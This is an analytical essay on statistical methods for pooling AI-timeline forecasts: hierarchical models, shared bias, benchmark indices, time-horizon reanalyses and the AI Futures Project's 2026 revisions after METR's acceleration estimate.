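Suppose five sources give median waits of 2, 3, 6, 12 and 25 years for the same milestone. Errors in waits behave more like factors than like fixed numbers of years, so we use natural logarithms. We assume each source has a log error of 0.5, which means it is typically off by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65. The logarithms of the waits are 0.69, 1.10, 1.79, 2.48 and 3.22. Their mean is 1.86, which converts back to 6.4 years.

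With τ at zero, the standard error of that mean is 0.5/√5 = 0.22. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 4.4 to 9.3 years. Four of the five sources lie outside it, which suggests that something is wrong.

To estimate τ, compare the scatter with what the errors alone would produce. The variance of the five logarithms is 1.05. Errors of 0.5 explain 0.25 of it, which leaves 0.80 for real differences between the sources:

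τ = √(1.05 − 0.25) = 0.89

The error of the mean is now √(1.05/5) = 0.46, and the range becomes 3.0 to 13.6 years.

The model also adjusts its estimate of each source's underlying answer, moving the 25-year source to about 18 years and the 2-year source to 2.6, because some of the distance between an extreme answer and the centre is probably noise. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, and sources with larger errors move further. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of AI evaluations, uses it to measure the effect of truncation in nine settings. Six settings clearly showed a negligible effect, and the other three were undecided until pooling resolved them using evidence from the six. This is reasonable if the settings really are similar. With timelines, partial pooling would move a single outlying forecast towards the others whether or not it was right.

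All of this assumes that the sources scatter around the truth. They might all be too early or too late together. Add a shared bias with a log deviation of 0.5, and the two variances add up:

√(0.46² + 0.5²) = 0.68

The range widens to between 2.1 and 19.5 years. More sources would shrink the first term but have no effect on the second:

| Sources, with the same centre and spread | Common centre, 90% range | With shared bias |
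|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 to 13.6 years | 2.1 to 19.5 years |
| 20 | 4.4 to 9.3 years | 2.6 to 15.8 years |
| 100 | 5.4 to 7.6 years | 2.8 to 14.8 years |
| No limit | 6.4 years | 2.8 to 14.6 years |

### Which of these is the forecast

The forecast is the range that includes the shared bias. The common centre is the estimate that the average source of this kind would give with unlimited data. Because these sources may share a bias, knowing the centre exactly would still leave uncertainty about when the milestone will arrive.

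| Quantity | 90% range | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common centre, sources don't differ | 4.4 to 9.3 years | 0% | 13% |
| Common centre, sources differ | 3.0 to 13.6 years | 0.5% | 29% |
| Arrival date (centre plus shared bias) | 2.1 to 19.5 years | 4% | 36% |
| Underlying answer of one more source | 1.2 to 33 years | 12% | 40% |

The median is 6.4 years in every row, so anyone who reports only the median will miss the difference. The difference matters most for the chance of arrival within two years.

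The last row forecasts a sixth source's estimate. It also forecasts the date only if the true date is like another draw from the same collection, as it would be if the sources were rival accounts and one of them was correct. An equally weighted linear pool of the five rests on nearly the same assumption, and its 90% range is almost the same, from 1.3 to 36 years. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the true date is probably near the middle of the sources or probably near one of them. The middle is the better guess for several estimates made by similar methods. But if AI soon automates its own research in one account and doesn't in another, a date between the two would be hard to justify, so the pool is safer.

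### Learning the spread from five sources

The estimate of 0.89 for τ is very uncertain because it is based on only five sources. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 2.4, so a typical source might differ from the centre by a factor of anywhere from about 1.5 to 11. Dropping the 25-year source alone would lower τ to 0.61 and the centre to 4.6 years.

With so little data, the prior on τ does much of the work. These ranges are for the common centre, before adding any shared bias:

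| Prior on τ | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 4.4 to 9.3 years |
| Two-thirds chance of being below 0.5 | 3.4 to 12.1 years |
| Two-thirds chance of being below 1 | 2.8 to 14.5 years |
| All values equally likely | about 2 to 21 years |

The second and third rows use the right-hand half of a normal curve. The third seems the most sensible for timelines. Published forecasts often differ by a factor of two or three, so a prior concentrated near zero would give too little weight to differences of that size, while the flat prior gives substantial weight to the possibility that sources typically differ by a factor of 50.

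The size of the shared bias is even harder to estimate, because the five answers contain no information about it. If the true log wait were 0.3 lower and the shared bias 0.3 higher, the answers would be the same. Only resolved forecasts could help, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a shared deviation of 0.5 is too small. In 2020 the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070, a wait of 50 years. If the early 2026 median of 2033 is right, the actual wait was 13 years, and the log error was 1.35. This is only one case, and it assumes the newer forecast is correct. But raising the shared deviation to 1.0 would widen the range for the arrival date to 1 to 39 years.

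The shared term also has to cover events that nobody can foresee, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, because such an event would make every source too early at once, as a shared bias does. For the same reason, σⱼ should be how far a source's median would move if the same people repeated the exercise with fresh data, not the width of the source's own timeline. A survey of thousands of researchers has a small σⱼ, even though each respondent's timeline may span decades.

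### Grouping sources by type

Two trend extrapolations probably have more in common with each other than with a survey. A third level in the model can represent this:

reported log wait = true log wait + shared bias + bias of the type + bias of the source + noise

Suppose the sources that gave 2 and 3 years are trend extrapolations, those that gave 6 and 12 are forecasters' judgments, and the one that gave 25 is a survey. The typical answers for the three types are 2.4, 8.5 and 25 years. Within each pair, the sources differ by no more than we would expect from their errors, so nearly all the disagreement is between types. Weighting the types equally moves the centre from 6.4 to 8.0 years. The 90% range becomes 2.7 to 24 years because the model now has only three independent answers, and ten more trend extrapolations would hardly narrow the range.

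Researchers in other fields handle overlap within groups in a similar way. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) combines results from 889 datasets, many of which come from studies that gave several questionnaires to the same people. Nobody knew how strongly the errors within a study were correlated, so the analysis assumed a correlation of 0.6, included two layers of random effects, and checked how much other correlations would change the answer. A timeline model would also have to assume a correlation within each group, include layered random effects, and test other correlations.

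Epoch AI also grouped forecasts by type in its review, but it did not estimate a spread within or between the groups.

### Whether surveys and trends belong together

You can model several sources as draws from one distribution only if they are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing their answers, you have no reason to expect any particular one to be further off than the others, or off in a particular direction. Surveys and trend extrapolations are not exchangeable. Surveyed researchers have mostly underestimated recent progress in AI, and the survey questions are often about a harder milestone. Trend extrapolations instead depend on a guess about what level of performance amounts to the milestone.

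Known differences like these belong in the model as corrections. If the forecaster believes the survey's 25 years is too long by a factor of two, entering it as 12.5 lowers the common centre from 6.4 to 5.6 years and τ from 0.89 to 0.65. The correction needs its own uncertainty, because the factor of two is a guess.

After such corrections, what remains may be close enough to exchangeable for the types of evidence to share a distribution at the upper level. Without the corrections, the types shouldn't share a distribution, because the model would treat a predictable bias as random scatter, and its centre would depend on how many surveys and how many trends happened to be on the list.

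### Pooling benchmarks

Latent-variable models are the most developed use of this kind of statistics in AI. They estimate something nobody can observe directly, such as an AI's general capability, from many imperfect measurements. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks. Few AI systems have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so the method links benchmarks through systems tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced this approach, partly to track progress over periods longer than any one benchmark lasts.

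Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

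The index is now a partly hierarchical Bayesian model. Each benchmark's slope and noise level come from distributions shared across benchmarks. The model estimates the widths of these distributions, which play the role of τ. A benchmark with few results therefore gets a slope close to the typical one, unless those results are strong evidence for a different one. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors, so the model doesn't pull one AI's score towards another's. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% interval for every other system relative to those two.

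*Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler model of the same family to a different collection of benchmark results, and its ranking of 74 AI systems was close to Epoch AI's. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one set of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the scale measures capability at real work, because both rankings come from benchmark scores and would share any flaw common to benchmarks.

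The index pools test scores, and Epoch AI deliberately leaves release dates out of the model, so a forecaster has to add a trend over time and decide what score counts as reaching the milestone. The forecast date should reflect the uncertainty in each system's score. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) accounts for this kind of uncertainty in a price index of AI services by computing the whole index once for each plausible set of capability scores, then combining the results. A forecaster could calculate an arrival date for each set in the same way.

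### Reanalysing time horizons

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post, comes closer to a timeline. It fits a Bayesian model to METR's results, in which a task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes a person, plus a random amount of its own. It also models ability over time directly, with four different trends. All four fit the data about equally well, but they give different dates for when AI will complete half of all tasks of a given length:

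| Trend | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Because the fits are so similar, averaging the trends as Marvel and Webb suggest would leave each with roughly its prior weight. In a comment, Korenblit added a trend that bends in early 2024 and compared it with a straight one. The bent trend got 64% of the weight under a method that rewards good predictions, but Korenblit called this a lean, not a clear win.

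The post also reports that METR's time horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Suppose an AI solves tasks of a given length and average difficulty 80% of the time. It might solve easier tasks of that length 95% of the time and harder ones 47%, which averages to 71%. Tasks would have to be shorter for the average to reach 80%.

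A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model and agreed with this reasoning, but got 80% time horizons about twice as *long* as METR's. The difference probably comes from how each model treats human times. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated the times for others, and only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The post treats all of the times as exact, so errors in the estimates look like real variation in difficulty. Its author acknowledges that this makes the intervals too narrow. In its March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR had guessed that Bayesian models would probably not move its results outside its existing intervals.

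Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use a similar structure for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, but fit it by maximum likelihood, without priors. Each task's difficulty depends on its length, a random amount specific to that task, and the family of related tasks it belongs to, much as a timeline source could belong to a type. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across that easier range may overstate how fast capability was growing, although Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons grew exponentially.

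### No full model yet

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full hierarchical timeline model. Such a model would pool trends, anchors, surveys and judgments, estimate how much they differ, and allow for a bias they all share. The Epoch Capabilities Index pools benchmarks, and the time-horizon models pool tasks, but each would supply only one line of evidence to a full model.

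The closest published forecast may be *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It uses three methods, based on time horizons, revenue, and uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). The AI Futures Project then combines the results in a mixture using fixed weights, with most of the weight on uplift.

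All three methods estimate the effective compute that an automated coder would require, and the same model of AI progress converts each estimate into a date. If that model overestimates how fast effective compute grows, all three dates will be too early. A hierarchical version would need a shared bias term for this error, and comparing the three dates would not reveal how large that term should be.

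## Informal triangulation compared with explicit models

Forecasters use judgment in place of a full hierarchical model. In *triangulation*, they compare the answers from several methods, consider why the answers differ, and settle on a forecast. The AI Futures Project starts with an explicit model and then triangulates. Its members publish the model's output using their own inputs, then an *all-things-considered* forecast that allows for what the model leaves out. They revised these forecasts in April, August and November 2026, and explained each revision in enough detail for readers to separate the data from the judgment.

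Until August they mainly forecast the automated coder, and their median dates moved steadily earlier:

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. Because of new METR results, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

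### The simple uplift model

In August Lifland and colleagues added two methods, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. Their favourite extrapolates programmers' uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

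log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. Other values for the inputs, one at a time, give these dates:

| Change | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Uplift is 1.04 today | April 2030 |
| Uplift is 4 today | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 7 months | February 2029 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

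The 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR experiment, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. METR (2026) called that experiment's data unreliable. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed the people AI helped most. The 4 is the average Anthropic staff reported in an internal survey in April.

The doubling times also come from surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer AI was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo points out that staff probably exaggerate, but that a constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the growth rate. But the first figure is a median for people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second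 is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the comparison could be off in either direction.

A wider survey by METR (2026) suggests slower growth. Its respondents put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, so the excess over 1 doubled in about 7 months. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of 20 months. With that doubling time, the simple model gives November 2033. These figures are probably too low for coding uplift, because they measure value rather than speed, and the same respondents reported a threefold gain in speed. They still show how much the forecast depends on who is surveyed.

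A reader of the August post pointed out a different problem with the target of 20, which is that a speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, the uplift would be 20, but the company still couldn't finish the work without its programmers. The full model partly addresses this by including the spread of difficulty among coding tasks and estimating the point at which AIs alone can do them all. But today's uplift is weak evidence about the hardest few percent, so that part of the estimate still depends on an assumed curve.

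### Three methods, three people

The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the authors guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Each author chose their own weights for the mixture, and uplift got the most weight because its target is the clearest. Time horizons are easier to measure, and revenue is the least direct sign of coding ability.

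The authors then adjusted the results by judgment. Lifland and colleagues give these final percentiles for the automated coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10% | 50% | 90% | Adjustment to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | One month earlier, slightly more confident |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | Later and less confident |
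| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | Later, for modelling mistakes and scarce data |

The forecasters' 10th percentiles are five months apart, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. They are colleagues who share a model and read the same reports, so they disagree mostly about what happens if current trends fail.

Halstead's adjustment is the easiest to examine. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead felt this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The same result comes from giving the model 80% of the weight and giving the rest to a pessimistic alternative, with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

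0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Other pairs of weights and alternatives would fit too, so readers can't tell whether Halstead thinks the model is probably a little wrong or possibly very wrong. For the delay between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, Halstead wrote the adjustment as a rule. Each simulated delay is equally likely to have a cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap, and a quarter of the simulations have a minimum of six months. Anyone who disagrees with the six-month minimum can change it and run the model again.

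### Whether the methods agreed independently

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods had given basically the same answer "independently", and this made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, which helped guard against choosing them to fit a particular date. But the methods had a lot in common, so they were not fully independent.

They all relied on the same model of AI progress and on thresholds that Kokotajlo had chosen. Someone who already expects an automated coder around 2028 will tend to choose thresholds for time horizon, uplift and revenue that seem right for the AI of 2028, without calculating them. In April, for example, he lowered a threshold because one AI had impressed him.

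The authors' inputs also overlapped. Kokotajlo read the survey data as implying a doubling time of 3.6 months, but he used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. With 3.6 months, the simple model gives November 2027 instead of May 2028. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. The authors disclosed this and said they had otherwise tried not to look at the results.

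If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three methods together provide about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. That would justify a range about 7% narrower than one method's, compared with 42% for three independent methods. Kokotajlo made only a slight adjustment, so his forecast was more reasonable than the word "independently" suggests. In a stronger test, three people would each set the inputs for one method without seeing the other two.

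### Grading a scenario

Kokotajlo's fourth check was to compare actual progress with the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described in detail how AI might progress from April 2025, with coding fully automated around the start of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario. They put the pace at about 65% in February and later raised it to 75%. By August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

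The separate measures varied far more than that. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion predicted in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, scores were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. Time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace measured against one curve and 66% against another. There are two curves because the one the group originally published contained an error.

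The scenario allowed 1.75 years for full automation of coding, so

arrival = 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ pace

A pace of 90% gives March 2027, 70% gives October 2027, and 60% gives early 2028. Kokotajlo saw another "interesting convergence" here and moved his median one month earlier. But time horizons, uplift and revenue were all among the measures graded, so this method reused data from the other three. The formula also assumes a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected growth in computing and staff to slow, and allowing for this made the date roughly half a year later, but the August calculation left it out.

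The authors' single most likely year was 2027, but their medians were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean they were too optimistic. Lifland's median for a similar milestone was 2030. If progress were even, a pace of about 35% would have matched that median, so AI was progressing about twice as fast as his central forecast.

### METR's estimate of acceleration

The November revision, by contrast, relied mostly on one new report. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewed its researchers and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9,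 and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 = 1.74, which is consistent with the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. METR's range for the whole speed-up was 1.3 to 3, so the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part. The figure of 1.4 for all developers becomes 1.3, which would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

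Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A factor of 1.7 for overall progress would require a much larger uplift for researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the uplift needed for overall progress to double. Training computation didn't speed up much, so researchers' improvements must have come two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find when people use up the easy ones faster,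 so Cotra settles on about ten times. Anthropic staff reported a factor of twelve in informal polls.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with an earlier estimate by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. By mid-2026 Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If half of a researcher's work is coding and AI helps with nothing else, that implies an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code for the same job. Either uplift roughly quadrupled within months, or AI was helping a lot with the rest of the work, or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

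Tadepalli is suspicious of the higher uplift estimates because a sevenfold uplift would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI, the median answers were 30% of their team's computation or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converts to an uplift of about 1.3. But the question compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the 1.3 figure excludes the help GPT-5.2 gave.

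Tadepalli's other explanation is that Anthropic had more computation for experiments than METR's readers assumed. Twice the usual amount is plausible, since a company whose researchers get faster will want to run more experiments, and it would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. If the speed of progress doubled, that would still leave a factor of 1.6 to explain.

### Six forecasts from nearly the same evidence

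Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate and other data to forecast a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Extrapolating researchers' uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extrapolating the share of research tasks automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own chart |
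| Extrapolating uplift gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Recent acceleration, self-reports |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that AI can keep improving itself through software alone |
| The group's full model, filtered | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

Most of these six forecasts fall within about a year of each other, but they aren't independent. At least three of them rely on METR's finding that progress had accelerated, and the staff polls behind the uplift figures appear in METR's report too. Anthropic's chart is a separate document, but it comes from the same company. If something unusual was happening at Anthropic, or if the index overstated its progress, most of the dates would be too early.

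Evidence from other companies is a better check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal data on real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Naam also found that the gap was growing, which would make the extrapolated dates too early. A constant gap needn't delay a forecast, because a forecaster can allow for it by requiring a longer time horizon on the benchmark.

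### Filtering a surprised model

For the last method in the table, the forecasters ran their existing model many times, with inputs drawn from their own distributions, and kept only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that level. In the runs they kept, AI was already about as good as a median researcher at choosing research directions in September, so the superhuman researcher arrived very soon afterwards. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the arrival date later, because it implied slower growth than those runs typically had.

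A filter treats 1.7 as an exact measurement. Suppose instead that the reading is uncertain, with an 80% range of 1.2 to 2.4 and errors that follow a log-normal curve. For a model whose runs have only three possible speed-ups, the probabilities change like this:

| True speed-up | Before METR's report | After an uncertain reading of 1.7 | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 72% | 57% | 0% |
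| 1.4 | 24% | 35% | 0% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 8% | 100% |

With the uncertain reading, the share of fastest runs rises from 4% to only 8%. If the error were half as large, it would rise to 29%. The February 2027 date therefore shows only what the model implies if the speed-up really was 1.7.

The model could also be wrong, which is a reason for a bigger change than the table shows. A forecaster who had kept some weight on a rival model in which 1.7 was unremarkable would now move much of their weight to it. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They still all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He thinks people who changed their minds dramatically had ignored earlier signs and should have done so months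 before.

### The case for judgment

Karnofsky defended informal judgment in a 2014 essay on *cluster thinking*. In what he calls sequence thinking, someone follows one chain of assumptions to its conclusion, so a single bad assumption can ruin the answer. In cluster thinking, they look at the question from several angles and limit the influence of any that might be seriously mistaken. Halstead's adjustment limits a model's influence in this way, because the weight on the alternative caps the forecast even if the model gives 100%.

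Lifland's record seems to support this approach. The timeline model published with *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder. Lifland distrusted the model because of problems he couldn't name, and put his own median at 2030. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes its replacement, he said he was glad he had chosen the later date, because it now looked more accurate. He said the same in August 2026.

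However, no superhuman coder existed yet, so Lifland was comparing his old forecast with a newer model, which gave later dates. By November he expected a superhuman AI *researcher* in 2027, which in his group's model comes after coding is automated. If the November forecast is right, his adjustment made the December 2028 forecast less accurate.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, had an intuition at the end of 2025 that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. The new model gave later dates than he felt were right, but he mostly went with the model. The evidence from 2026 has so far favoured his intuition. Neither case is much of a test, since both depend on forecasts that haven't resolved.

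### Hidden weights and convenient stopping points

The trouble with judgment is that other people can't see how it works. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He listed his sources, and three of them gave their own figures for that date: about 70% from a survey of researchers, 80% from biological anchors and 20% from the semi-informative priors. He didn't state any weights. If the forecast were a weighted average of these three, many combinations would produce 67%:

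| Survey | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 6% | 67% |
| 43% | 43% | 14% | 67% |
| 0% | 78% | 22% | 67% |

Reviewers who examined the forecast in 2022 found it consistent with its sources and asked for the weights. Any forecast between 20% and 80% would also have been consistent with those sources. Without the weights, nobody could say how much the forecast should change when Cotra's growth rates turned out to be too low. It would not change at all in the first row, but would change a great deal in the last. The reviewers also noted that six of the nine analyses Karnofsky listed came from the foundation he helped run, a fact he had disclosed.

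Informal judgment also has no set stopping point. People tend to look hard for mistakes in a result they dislike and stop looking when they reach a result that seems natural, a habit called *motivated stopping*. In August Kokotajlo considered the three methods and the graded scenario, noted that he knew of no other argument strong enough to move him much, and stopped. That may have been right, but outsiders can't tell whether he would also have stopped if the methods had given 2035.

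A forecaster's answer can depend on when they stop checking it. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings and used a sevenfold uplift to account for them. About two weeks later, Tadepalli rejected that uplift after working out what it would imply. Forecasters can guard against this problem by listing their checks before they see any results. Lifland partly does this by publishing every adjustment he considered, including those he didn't make.

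### Finding mistakes in an explicit model

Explicit models contain mistakes as well, but outsiders can find them. In 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal took apart the model behind *AI 2027*. One objection was to its assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings take

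5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The time horizon in this model becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it starts. An AI that can do 15-minute tasks would reach tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) in 37 months, and one that can only do one-second tasks would get there in 45, just eight months later. If the doubling time were constant, the difference would be 49 months. Forecasts from a model like this hardly depend on how capable AI is today, which ought to be the model's main input.

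The AI Futures Project still prefers an accelerating curve. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. That is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when or how fast. Assuming steady doublings, with his other inputs unchanged, moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder in the December 2025 model five years later, to 2034. This sensitivity was one reason for adding the uplift method.

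The AI Futures Project conceded other faults when it replaced the old model. The old model left out both the increasing difficulty of research as it advances and the computation that experiments need. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. With Lifland's inputs, the new model's central date for the superhuman coder was up to five years later. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help along the way.

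METR's report suggests that this last correction may have gone too far. The authors estimated that a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 was five months ahead of the original scenario. The old model may have been closer to the truth here partly because of its errors, but they still aren't worth keeping. Because the model was explicit, its authors now know which part to examine, which they couldn't have known if they had relied on intuition.

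### Choosing between the approaches

The AI Futures Project's forecasts combine triangulation with a weighted mixture. A hierarchical model would handle the same evidence in a third way:

| | Triangulation | Weighted mixture | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Readers see the reasons but rarely the weights | Readers can see and change the weights | All assumptions are explicit, but few readers can check them |
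| Dependence | The forecaster can allow for it, if they notice it | Ignored, unless the weights allow for it | Included, but someone must guess the shared bias |
| Conflict | The forecaster looks for the cause, or picks a favourite | Both answers stay in the forecast | The range widens, sometimes around a date that no source supports |
| Effort | Low | Moderate, once the methods exist | High |
| Revision | Fast, but hard for others to repeat | Change one input or weight and rerun | Refit the model, and perhaps rethink its priors |

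In November, when speed mattered, the AI Futures Project published its revision five days after METR's report and warned that the revision might contain modelling errors. A hierarchical model would probably have taken longer, and one dominant new source would have given it little basis for estimating a spread. It would have been more useful in August, when a term for shared bias would have kept the agreement between the three methods from looking like strong confirmation.

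The August mixture had a simpler weakness because its methods all shared one model. That model assigned a very low probability to a speed-up, so changing the methods' weights could not have raised the probability much. Adding a component for the possibility that the model was wrong would have helped, and Halstead's adjustment is close to this.

A mixture is probably the best way to handle the dispute over METR's report. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if the speed-up really was about 1.7, and 15% if it was much smaller. With equal weights the forecast is 37.5%, and with 70% of the weight on METR's figure it is 46.5%. Two people who disagree can then see whether they differ about the measurement or about what follows from it. The forecaster still has to choose the 60%, the 15% and the weights by judgment, but critics can challenge each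 number, and the forecaster can revise it after the next METR report.

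## Reporting the uncertainty

To check a combined forecast, readers need the definition of the milestone, any conditions, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown, and the whole probability curve, including the chance that the milestone comes very late or never. They also need each component before pooling, the weights, and the results under other weights and correlations. For example, a 40% chance by 2030 could be the average of two sources that both gave 40%, or of one that gave 75% and one that gave 5%. In the second case, a reader who distrusts one source can drop it and get a different answer, but only if the forecaster published both figures.

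Lifland and colleagues did much of this in November. They stated the condition their forecast depended on, gave each method's date separately, and disclosed that their own model had put the chance of the reported speed-up at less than 4%. Most people who hear about a forecast are told only a single year.

### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the start of 2027, when AI automates all coding in the *AI 2027* scenario, as the date its authors expected. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction from early 2026, explains that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when they began the first draft and 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031.

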